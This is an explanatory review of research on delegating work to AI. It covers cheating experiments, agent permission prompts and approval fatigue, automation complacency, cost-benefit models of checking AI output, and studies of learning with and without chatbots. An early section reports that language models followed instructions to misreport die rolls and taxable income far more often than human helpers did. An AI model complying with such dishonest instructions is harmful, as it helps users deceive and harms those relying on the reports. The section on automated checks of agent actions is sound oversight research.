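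| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could ask for profit without describing a lie. In a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate, about half did, and the shares among them were almost the same as in the first experiment.

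The 15 percent is close to the roughly 14 percent that random choice would produce, because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest. Köbis and colleagues also analysed how high the reported numbers were and reached the same main conclusions, so the dial probably did encourage cheating, but the table exaggerates the contrast.

A third set of experiments examined instructions written in ordinary sentences, which is how most people now instruct an AI. By their own account, people asked for some cheating in about 25 percent of their instructions, close to the rate among those who had to spell out every rule. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. In a later experiment about declaring income for tax, participants did intend slightly more cheating when they delegated to machines. They wanted machines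 to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human helpers to declare 85.0 percent.

The helpers differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human helpers complied about 25 to 40 percent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models complied about 95 percent of the time in the die-roll task and about 60 percent in the tax task. Someone who gives a dishonest job to a machine instead of a colleague often loses the chance that the helper will object.

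The researchers reduced this by adding warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting worked best when it appeared at the end of the user's message, while general reminders about honesty did less. A user who wants to cheat won't add the ban, so the company running the system would have to write one for every kind of task. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. The sums were small, at most 60 cents for ten rolls, and people might behave differently when they could lose a job or a degree. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

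### Previews, permissions and logs

The students in the OpenClaw study most often asked for better previews (15 of 20), followed by stronger confirmation prompts and better security guarantees (13 each). Adults surveyed by Wheeler and colleagues also sometimes asked to keep the final say. Pochampally and colleagues propose four designs that would give users more control but have not yet tested any.

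One option is to show the user any irreversible or outward-facing action before the agent takes it, as an email program shows a draft. The user then has to wait for each preview and read it. A full preview may be impossible for longer tasks, because the agent can't show which hotel it will book until it has seen which ones have rooms. He and colleagues suggest a trial run in simulation, so the user can inspect the outcome and decide whether to step in. That would expose errors like the missing currency transaction, but someone has to build a realistic simulation first.

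Another design sets permission by type of action, as phones do for apps. A student could tell the agent to always ask before sending an email, never ask before searching a folder, and ask only the first time it writes files, then remember her answer. This fits the ratings well, since students wanted very different treatment for the email and the tuition search. But she has to set the rules before she knows what will come up, and if there are too many settings, she may allow everything or block everything.

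An activity log takes less attention at the time, because the agent keeps working while it lists the files it has opened or changed. The eight surprised students could have learned about the schedule file from a log and then deleted it. A log would not have helped with the email, because the professor would already have it. A long log is also tedious to read, and people may ignore it. Pochampally and colleagues also propose that the agent clearly mark when it moves from giving advice to taking action, though this would interrupt the work somewhat.

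### Do people approve more with experience?

The best usage data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which for most of its history has asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many approval requests stop paying close attention to them.

Experienced users automatically approve an AI agent's actions more often than new users do, and they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rises over hundreds of sessions. In Anthropic's study of its users, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with around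 ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent.

Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures are consistent with that interpretation but don't prove it. The agent asked for approval by default, so some new users may not have known they could change the setting. A new user can refuse an action when the agent asks, but someone who has turned off the requests has to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if nobody is watching more closely. Stepping in also can't stop an email unless the user does it before the agent sends it.

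Newer figures suggest that approving each step often fails as a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of requests to run an individual action. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test how people respond to harmful ones, the company had an outside firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

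The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a student whose thesis is on the same laptop. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent would overstate the effect of repetition if they did. Even so, asking people about everything seems unlikely to protect them for long.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. This supports asking for approval rarely and about larger decisions. It doesn't show that people catch hidden errors, since a programmer can reject a plan because she wants something else. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* accepted most of the flawed plans they saw.

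A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the requests with an automated check that blocks risky actions, and in October it announced that the check would also be the default for most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. The check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

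An automated check suits actions that almost anyone would consider harmful, such as deleting a project's files. It is less suited to the email, because whether to send it depends on what the student wants to say to the professor and when. Anthropic's published figures come from programming, so they don't show how often people would stop such an email if the agent showed it to them first.

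## Why people stop checking AI output

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though each one appeared on screen with a request for permission. Psychologists had produced similar lapses in the laboratory more than 30 years earlier with much simpler machines.

### Missed failures in a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. People did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and people had to catch those themselves. The share it caught stayed high or stayed low in some conditions, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in others.

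After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine stayed constant caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. They could evidently spot failures, but tended to miss them when they had other work and the automation had behaved the same way for a while. The constant routines included an unreliable one, so consistent behavior may be enough to make people less watchful, even when the automation performs poorly.

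A student who reads a chatbot's summary while writing an essay is also dividing her attention. The chatbot's reliability varies, perhaps being higher for dates than for references, and noticing this might keep her alert. But if she never finds out which answers were wrong, its reliability will seem constant to her.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the system's wrong advice. A student who overlooks a missing appendix because her agent didn't mention it has made an error of omission. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that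 training and instructions do not prevent it. The review covers older decision aids, but it gives little reason to expect that a notice under the chat window saying the AI can make mistakes would help much.

### When a check is worth its cost

A missed error isn't always a sign of complacency, because some checks cost more than they save. A simple model says that checking pays when

p × d × L > c

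Here p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that checking finds it, L is the time lost if the error gets through, and c is the time checking takes. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5 percent of the time, a check takes five minutes, and a student finds 80 percent of the errors she looks for. An error in her reading list would waste an hour, while an error in the formula for her lab analysis would waste ten hours.

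| Task | Loss from an error | Average saving from a check | Cost of a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading list | 60 minutes | 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| Lab formula | 600 minutes | 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |

The break-even loss is 125 minutes (5 divided by 0.04). Below that, she saves time on average by accepting the answer unread, though she will sometimes regret it.

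In practice she doesn't know p and has to estimate it from experience, which can easily mislead her. At an error rate of 5 percent, about 36 percent of users would meet no error in their first 20 tasks (0.95²⁰), and some of them will conclude that the tool doesn't make any. Missed errors make this worse. Someone who checks all 20 answers and catches 80 percent of errors on average has a 44 percent chance of finding none (0.96²⁰).

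Twenty correct answers in a row are weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that was wrong 14 percent of the time would still get 20 in a row right about once in 20 attempts. For the lab formula, checking is worthwhile as long as the error rate is above roughly 1 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below that, the student would need nearly 290 answers in a row that she knew were right.

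Her chance of finding an error depends on what she knows. If she barely understands the formula and would find only a tenth of the errors, a check saves three minutes on average but takes five, so under the model, she is better off skipping it. She still loses an average of 30 minutes per unchecked formula (0.05 × 600). The model only compares checking with not checking, so it doesn't address whether she should have given the chatbot the task or whether she should ask a classmate who understands the formula.

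It also leaves out two benefits of checking. First, occasional checks are how she learns what p is, and a few that look wasteful may save her from trusting a bad tool all term. Second, going through a correct answer may teach her something. The rule then becomes p × d × L + b > c, where b is the value of what she learns. Checking the reading list would be worthwhile only if b were more than 2.6 minutes.

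### Counting both kinds of mistake

Researchers who want to know whether people check well enough usually measure what people accept. The two rates that Pitts and colleagues used, the share of wrong answers accepted (overreliance) and the share of right answers rejected (underreliance), work for any set of answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a student 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

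| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |

She accepted 12 of the 20 wrong answers, so her overreliance rate is 60 percent. She rejected 8 of the 80 right answers, so her underreliance rate is 10 percent. Although she rejected 8 answers of each kind, the two rates differ greatly because right answers were four times as common. Raw counts of each mistake can therefore mislead.

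She accepts 90 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, a difference of 30 percentage points, so she can tell them apart to some degree. A student who accepted answers without reading them would show no difference, however many she accepted.

These rates become hard to measure as AI improves. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, a researcher has to watch a student for a long time to see how she handles errors. Experimenters therefore plant errors, but frequent errors may make people more alert than usual.

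### What students did with ChatGPT's advice

The researchers behind *Do Students Rely on AI?* watched students use a chatbot on real course material. In the autumn of 2023, they replaced the human peers in a Johns Hopkins University study programme with ChatGPT for the first 30 minutes of some sessions. Students worked on quizzes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. The paper sorts the 315 conversations into 12 scenarios, and adding up the counts gives this picture:

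| ChatGPT's advice | Student followed it | Student did not follow it | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 131 | 81 | 62% |
| Correct but irrelevant | 2 | 45 | 4% |
| Wrong | 30 | 26 | 54% |

The overreliance rate was therefore 54 percent, and the underreliance rate for relevant advice was 38 percent. These rates suggest that students followed wrong advice nearly as readily as right advice (54 versus 62 percent), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that students did not generally overrely on the chatbot, because they ignored good advice and answered wrongly in 46 conversations but followed wrong advice to a wrong answer in only 13. But ChatGPT gave good, relevant advice almost four times as often as wrong advice, so students had far more chances to ignore good advice than to follow wrong advice.

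The paper also gives conflicting counts of students who followed correct but irrelevant advice to a wrong answer, with 46 in a note and 1 in the table. Only the table's count fits the total of 315 conversations. This means there were 14 cases of what the paper calls inappropriate reliance, rather than the 59 that the note's count would give.

Even the corrected rates are rough. Students who followed wrong advice got the quiz question right in 17 of 30 cases (57 percent), while those who followed correct, relevant advice got it right only 50 percent of the time, which is strange if the labels are accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o, another AI model, label the conversations, and told it to mark a conversation as wrong if any of the chatbot's messages contained an error. Some students counted as following wrong advice may therefore have followed a later message that was right. GPT-4o agreed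 with human labels more than 85 percent of the time, but the researchers tested this on fewer than 30 conversations.

The logs also don't show who checked. A student who followed wrong advice may have accepted it unread, or may have read it carefully and missed the error. Students whose prompts stayed close to the wording of the quiz question were more likely to follow the advice, which may be a sign that they were handing over the whole question. But this is only a correlation, and they may instead have been the students who found the question hardest.

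These students were also new to the tool, and nearly half used it for only one question. That makes the study a poor test of complacency, which grows as a person gets used to a machine.

### Routine use and the habit of reflection

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed more experienced users about habits that checking depends on. They analysed answers from 299 STEM students at five North American universities, collected between April and June 2025. Students rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three habits of thought: reflection (monitoring one's own understanding and noticing gaps in it), critical thinking (questioning evidence and considering alternatives), and need for understanding (wanting to know why something works as well as how to do it).

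Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely (a standardised coefficient of 0.64). Those who used it more reported less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need for understanding (−0.21). In the model, a student one standard deviation above average in routine use would score about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower on reflection.

None of the questions about these habits measured whether students checked a chatbot's answers. The connection is still plausible, because a student who seldom asks herself whether a paragraph makes sense will probably not notice when it doesn't. In the checking model, losing that habit would lower d and make checks less frequent.

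The links were similar for students in earlier and later years and for those with more and less experience of AI, so experience didn't appear to protect them. This agrees with the older finding that practice doesn't eliminate complacency, although the study split 299 people into groups and so had little power to detect a modest difference. Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, and that greater use was in turn linked to reporting less of all three habits.

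Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that students may be in a "cognitive debt cycle", in which those who delegate get less practice at thinking problems through, find it harder to do alone, and so delegate more. They surveyed students only once, so they can't test this, and they acknowledge that their results show associations, not causes. The association could also arise because students who never liked puzzling over things have more reason to use a chatbot. The paper also contains statistical errors. It reports an estimate of −0.39 for the link from trust to reflection through use, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45, which doesn't include the estimate. The direction of the results is therefore more believable than their exact size.

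### Feeling in command of an unread essay

Many students who use AI heavily don't see themselves as passive. Dai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *To cheat or not to cheat?*, surveyed 1,045 undergraduates in China and interviewed seven students. One interviewee, a final-year student of Russian, said she felt largely in control because she developed each idea with the AI before moving on. Yet she had submitted an AI-written thesis and didn't know what she had written when her teacher asked. A first-year cybersecurity student described becoming "a reviewer" of the AI's code.

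A student can choose the topic, word the prompt and ask for changes without reading the result closely enough to find a false claim. She may still feel that she has supervised the work, because she made decisions throughout.

The interviewees sometimes checked. The cybersecurity student asked a chatbot whether its references were real, looked again and found that only the first was. An engineering student caught every error in a set of worked problems, but near a deadline had "submitted it directly without really looking". The student of Russian preferred her textbook when revising for an exam because she knew the chatbot wasn't always right. The checking model would predict much of this, since five minutes are harder to spare near a deadline and learning something false does more harm before an exam.

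This explanation fits another interviewee less well. Asked whether they would still trust the AI after it contradicted itself, an information technology student said yes, "because by now I rely on it more and more". A contradiction is a reason to expect more errors, so this student seems to have kept trusting the AI out of habit, despite the evidence. Seven interviews can't show how common that is. Teachers on the research team conducted the interviews, so students may have understated how often they handed in work they hadn't read.

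In the survey, students who felt in control of AI were about as likely as others to depend on it (a correlation of 0.04). They also reported checking its output more (0.60), so the survey doesn't support the idea that confidence in one's control goes with carelessness.

Students' reports of their own checking may not be reliable, though. On average they rated themselves 5.46 out of 7 for habits such as comparing AI output with their own reasoning before accepting it. They averaged 3.77 on another scale that covered roughly the opposite, using the output directly and skipping verification. If both scales measured one stable habit, students who scored high on one should score low on the other, but the correlation was only −0.24. The engineering student is an example of how someone could truthfully report both habits.

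Dai and colleagues report that students who habitually checked AI output were less dependent on AI (−0.285), but only after accounting for trust, impulsivity and fear of missing out. Without those adjustments, the correlation between checking and dependence was close to zero (−0.04). Students who checked more also trusted AI more, and trust was associated with greater dependence, which may have hidden a protective effect of checking. All of these survey results are correlational, so they don't show that teaching students to check would make them less dependent. About three-quarters of the respondents were also in one province.

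### Explanations and prompts to think first

Explaining an AI's reasoning often doesn't stop people from accepting its wrong answers. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reviewed evidence that people given explanations still followed wrong suggestions, and that explanations sometimes made them do so more often. People seem to have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent, without studying its content. In terms of the model, an explanation can lower a person's estimate of p without improving d.

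Buçinca and colleagues then tested a different approach, taken from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty judgement. Designers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. The experiment had 199 people look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Some worked alone. Others saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation straight away, in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was. The rest used one of three designs meant to make them think:

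- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to request it.
- They made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

Together, these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the plain explanations, but people still followed wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so such designs may do least for the students who are most tempted to skip the effort.

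The second design is easy to copy without special software. A student can write down her thesis and three main points before asking a chatbot for an outline. She can then compare the outline with her notes and check the places where they disagree.

That experiment used a simulated AI that recommended ingredients, which is very different from a language model that produces pages of text. In a 2025 study by He and colleagues, people could edit a language-model agent's plans, but this didn't make their trust more accurate. However, being able to edit a plan doesn't direct people's attention to what might be wrong with it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that drew people's attention to possible problems in a plan.

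In one study, 214 people did writing tasks with AI help, such as one based on a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Suppose the plan for the product reviews began by counting complaints. Someone examining its assumptions might notice that it treats every complaint as equally serious, while someone considering a different first step might imagine sorting the reviews by date instead.

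Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental load. This is encouraging because the earlier designs had worked best where people found them hardest. Doing both exercises brought no clear advantage, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that combining prompts may even be harmful. Asking about assumptions may have worked better than asking what-if questions because it directs people to possible errors in the plan itself, while what-if questions can lead them to think about a plan nobody intends to use.

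But people considered the what-if question more helpful. In both experiments, users' opinions were a poor guide to what worked, so a company that chose between such features by customer ratings could easily choose the wrong one.

The experiment covered professional writing tasks and did not follow people for weeks. Someone who answers the same question about assumptions every day may start to type anything that makes the draft appear, much as programmers come to click through approval requests. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, who found that step-by-step guidance could keep novice programmers engaged and prevent passive copying by requiring them to explain their reasoning before they received AI-generated code.

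### Is it rational to stop checking?

People who skip checks can reasonably argue that models make fewer mistakes every year, so a person who checks as much as she did in 2023 is probably wasting time. Choudhuri and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that delegation may be a rational response to courses that reward efficiency and impose few immediate consequences for shallow work.

The model also supports the reply. If the error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent and nothing else changes, checking the lab formula saves an average of 2.4 minutes but takes five. An error would have to waste almost 21 hours before a five-minute check saved more time than it took. Few of the plans, messages and summaries that students delegate carry such a risk, so for many of them it is sensible to accept the answer without checking it.

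But as AI improves, people also give it larger jobs, and an error in a whole dissertation analysis does more harm than an error in one formula. If a model errs a tenth as often on jobs where a mistake does ten times as much harm, checking is worth as much as before. The time a check takes can also change. If an agent reports a tuition deadline and links to the right line of the letter, checking might take 30 seconds instead of five minutes. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, that brings the break-even loss back down from 21 hours to 125 minutes.

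An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose 100 answers contain five errors, four of them among 20 references and one among the other 80 answers. Each error the student misses loses her an hour, and she again finds 80 percent of the errors in the answers she checks. Checking everything takes 500 minutes and saves 240. Checking only the references takes 100 minutes and saves 192. She is right not to check everything, but she should still check the references.

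Checking only the risky answers works if a student knows which ones are risky and has good reasons for skipping the rest. The simulator experiments suggest that people often stop checking for other reasons, such as having something else to do. A student might skip checking a packing list because she has decided it isn't worth five minutes. She may think she is making the same calculation when she stops checking her references because the last 20 looked fine, but 20 references aren't enough to show that the rest aren't worth checking.

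Skipping a check may be rational for the student but bad for someone else. If she adds an unchecked figure to a group presentation and it turns out to be wrong, she may be embarrassed for a minute while a classmate spends the weekend redoing the charts. Choudhuri and colleagues propose changing what students themselves stand to lose, for example by having them write code with AI and then debug and adapt it without AI in a supervised lab. They have not tested this idea.

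If a chatbot never made a mistake, p would be zero and the rule would become b > c. Checking a packing list would then be pointless, but going through a proof that a student must reproduce in an exam could still be worth much more than five minutes.

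## What happens to performance when the AI is taken away

A student who must reproduce a proof in an exam learns it by trying to recall each step. Recalling a step makes it easier to recall next time, and getting one wrong shows her what she has misunderstood. If a chatbot writes out the proof, she hands in better homework but misses this practice. Microsoft (2025) points out in a review of evidence for educators that researchers first studied the benefits of language models in industry, mainly as productivity gains; experiments on what students learn came later.

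A chatbot can also help a student learn, for example by explaining a step that the textbook skips. The net effect depends on how much of the work she still does and how much she learns from it. Suppose she has 12 practice problems and gains one unit of skill from each one she works through alone, for a total of 12. With AI explanations, she gains 1.5 units from each problem she attempts but nothing from those she copies. She then gains 15 units if she copies two problems, 12 if she copies four, and 9 if she copies six. She could hand in 12 correct answers every time, so her teacher couldn't tell the difference from her homework marks.

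### Tests without AI, side by side

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to practise with or without AI, then tested everyone without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024) did this in maths lessons at a Turkish high school. Liu, Christian and colleagues (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. Wu, Belem and colleagues (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 2026) used logic puzzles. Contractor and Reyes (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*) had undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US study an unfamiliar technology and write an essay about it.

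| Experiment | People | Task | Delay before the test | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Maths | Same lesson | Open chatbot: 17% lower than without AI. Hint-giving tutor: no difference |
| Liu and colleagues, first | 305 adults | Fractions | None | Solved 57%, against 74% without AI |
| Liu and colleagues, replication | 585 adults | Fractions | None | Solved 71%, against 77% |
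| Liu and colleagues, third | 168 adults | Reading comprehension | None | Solved 76%, against 89% |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 adults | Logic puzzles | A short break | Equally accurate, but slower if help had been cheap |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Learning about a new topic | Minutes, then a week | 0.27 standard deviations higher both times |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, which lets researchers compare results from different tests. A gain of 0.27 standard deviations would lift an average student to about the 61st percentile.

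### The open chatbot and the hint-giving tutor

The Turkish experiment ran over four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher explained the topic, and pupils practised and then took an exam on very similar problems with no laptop, book or notes (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). During practice, one group had only textbooks and class notes, another had a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor built on the same model, GPT-4.

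In practice, pupils using the open chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group, and those using the tutor scored 127 percent higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the open chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same. The 17 percent is a relative difference, which Contractor and Reyes convert to 0.19 standard deviations. They give the spread of scores as 0.277, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, so the loss would be about five points out of 100.

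Unlike the open chatbot, the tutor had teacher-written instructions that made it give step-by-step hints instead of answers, and the researchers had supplied it with the correct solutions. The open chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time, and most pupils asked it for the answer and copied it, so some of the harm may have come from practising with wrong answers. Because the tutor always had both features, the randomised experiment can't show how much the hints alone contributed.

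Current models rarely get school maths wrong, so the harm from wrong answers has probably shrunk. Later experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers were not the only cause. They gave their assistant, which ran on GPT-5, the correct solution to every fraction problem, and people still did worse once the assistant was taken away.

The tutor prevented a drop in exam scores but didn't raise them. Pupils who used it scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, then did no better in the exam. They believed they had done better, and pupils with the open chatbot believed they had learned as much as everyone else. Pupils in either group would have misjudged their progress if they had relied on their practice scores or on how the lesson felt.

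### Losing the assistant without warning

In the first fractions experiment, people worked through 12 problems, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant could type "answer?" and get the solution. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

The 17-point gap in that experiment is probably larger than AI's true effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. After all exclusions, the group without AI had lost 26 percent of its members and the AI group 3 percent, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

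For the replication, the researchers screened people with three easy problems before the AI appeared, and each group then lost about 12 percent of its participants. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups saw the screen change. The gap between the groups fell to six points, which is the better estimate.

People who had used AI also skipped more problems. In the first experiment, they skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent in the other group. Even if they would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap. The same is true in the other two experiments, although the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the replication. At least half of the gap therefore came from people who tried a problem and got it wrong.

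The researchers suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so that working alone feels harder than before. People who don't try problems also don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them directly. Participants paid a flat fee may also have been annoyed to lose their assistant, and that annoyance would wear off.

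These results suggest that people who had used AI had practised less, were less willing to make an effort, or both. They are not evidence of deskilling, because a session of about 13 minutes is too short for an adult to lose the ability to add fractions. The test came immediately after the session, so the results don't show whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

At the end of the replication, people with access to the assistant reported how they had mainly used it:

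| Use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| (Group with no assistant) | | 77% |

People who asked the assistant for answers had a solve rate 12 points lower than the group that never had one, while asking for hints appeared to do no harm. Some of the lower solve rate among people who asked for answers could reflect differences between people rather than the effect of using the assistant. People who ignored the assistant had a solve rate 12 points higher than the group without one, even though both groups had practised without AI, probably because people who ignore an assistant tend to be better at fractions or keener on them.

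The groups did not differ significantly on the three problems they solved beforehand, which is some evidence against this, but those problems were easy. Because participants were randomly assigned, the study still shows that having the assistant lowered scores on average. The people who took answers from it are the most likely to have been harmed, but how much is uncertain.

### Programmers, puzzles and brain recordings

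Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Contractor and Reyes report that those who learned it with an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later test without one. According to Wu and colleagues, the engineers' understanding of concepts, code reading and debugging all suffered, but some ways of working with the assistant preserved learning. The sample was small, but the result is relevant to who is at risk, because these engineers could already program and still learned less about a new tool.

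Wu and colleagues gave people logic puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five clues. Everyone solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In the middle phase, one group had no help. The other two groups could reveal the position of a random object. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each reveal lost them 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

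People who never asked for help improved with practice, from placing 2.0 objects correctly per minute to 3.9. In the final phase, the three groups were about equally accurate, but those who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI and 87 for the group offered expensive help.

The evidence on how people used the help is weaker, because participants chose this for themselves. Each extra minute spent working alone in the 20-minute middle phase was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers in the final phase, though this result was only just statistically significant. The number of requests for help did not predict improvement. This suggests that thinking about a problem before asking for help may matter more than how often a student asks. It may also be that people who enjoy puzzles work alone for longer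 and would improve more anyway.

In a study whose title refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while people wrote essays, some with a chatbot. Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that chatbots may reduce mental engagement and weaken people's later writing without AI, but Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples.

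The brain recordings would be hard to interpret even with a larger sample. Lower brain activity during a task suggests that the person is doing less, which is the usual reason for delegating it. To find out whether a student has learned less about her subject, researchers would need to test her own writing later, and a small study gives only an imprecise answer.

### When access to AI helped

Students in the Middlebury experiment had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use any AI tool they liked, and about two-thirds of those did. Immediately afterwards, the students took a test without AI. Those who hadn't had access answered 56.3 percent of questions correctly, and access raised the score by 6.7 percentage points. A week later, on a test with twice as many questions, the advantage was 5.1 points. Both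 gains equal 0.27 standard deviations because scores were less spread out on the second test.

Cheating may have inflated the first result. Students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during that test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the immediate gain, which makes the gain a week later more convincing.

The difference between the Middlebury students and the Turkish pupils may have more to do with their tasks than with how wisely they used AI. In a maths lesson, the chatbot takes over solving problems, which is the skill the exam tests. At Middlebury, AI mostly saved students work on the essay, while the test covered facts and concepts. Students with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, so they may have swapped one kind of practice for another.

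A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, students who had had access wrote more clearly (by 0.30 standard deviations) and kept closer to the question (by 0.26), although that explanation would predict worse essays. Their essays were also better overall, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they knew the topic better and so had more to say. They had also missed very little writing practice, just a single essay.

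The students' chat logs also allow a comparison between those who had AI draft for them and those who asked it for explanations. Students who had AI draft for them wrote much better essays while they had it (0.54 standard deviations above the group without access), but a week later they scored about the same as that group (0.02 above). Students who asked for explanations scored only 0.05 above the group without access at first and 0.22 above it later, though the later difference could be due to chance. On the later knowledge test, both scored higher than the group without access, by 0.29 for those who asked for explanations and 0.19 for those who had AI draft, but neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level. As with the fractions, students chose for themselves how to use the chatbot.

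The gains were also uneven. Students in the bottom quarter by grades or admission test scores gained only about 0.05 standard deviations, while those in the third quarter by test scores gained 0.40. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, 2024) likewise found that language models widened the gap between students with more and less prior knowledge. Students who already know something about a topic can ask better questions and are more likely to understand the replies.

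Other positive results come from tools designed for teaching. Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active learning in class, in a college physics course, and found that students learned more with the tutor. This was a demanding comparison because the alternative was good teaching, but it is a poor guide to what a general chatbot does for a student at home. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems with ready-made help or none. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who got none. Because the help was prepared in advance, learners had little chance to hand over further problems to the AI.

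Few experiments have tested people after a delay. Contractor and Reyes describe two as the only other studies of retention. One tested people on writing cover letters after a day, and the other on modifying code after a week. Both found gains of 0.41 standard deviations, though the coding result was only marginally significant. But Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed lasting losses. A delay does not reliably reverse a loss or a gain.

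### Why pooled results look better

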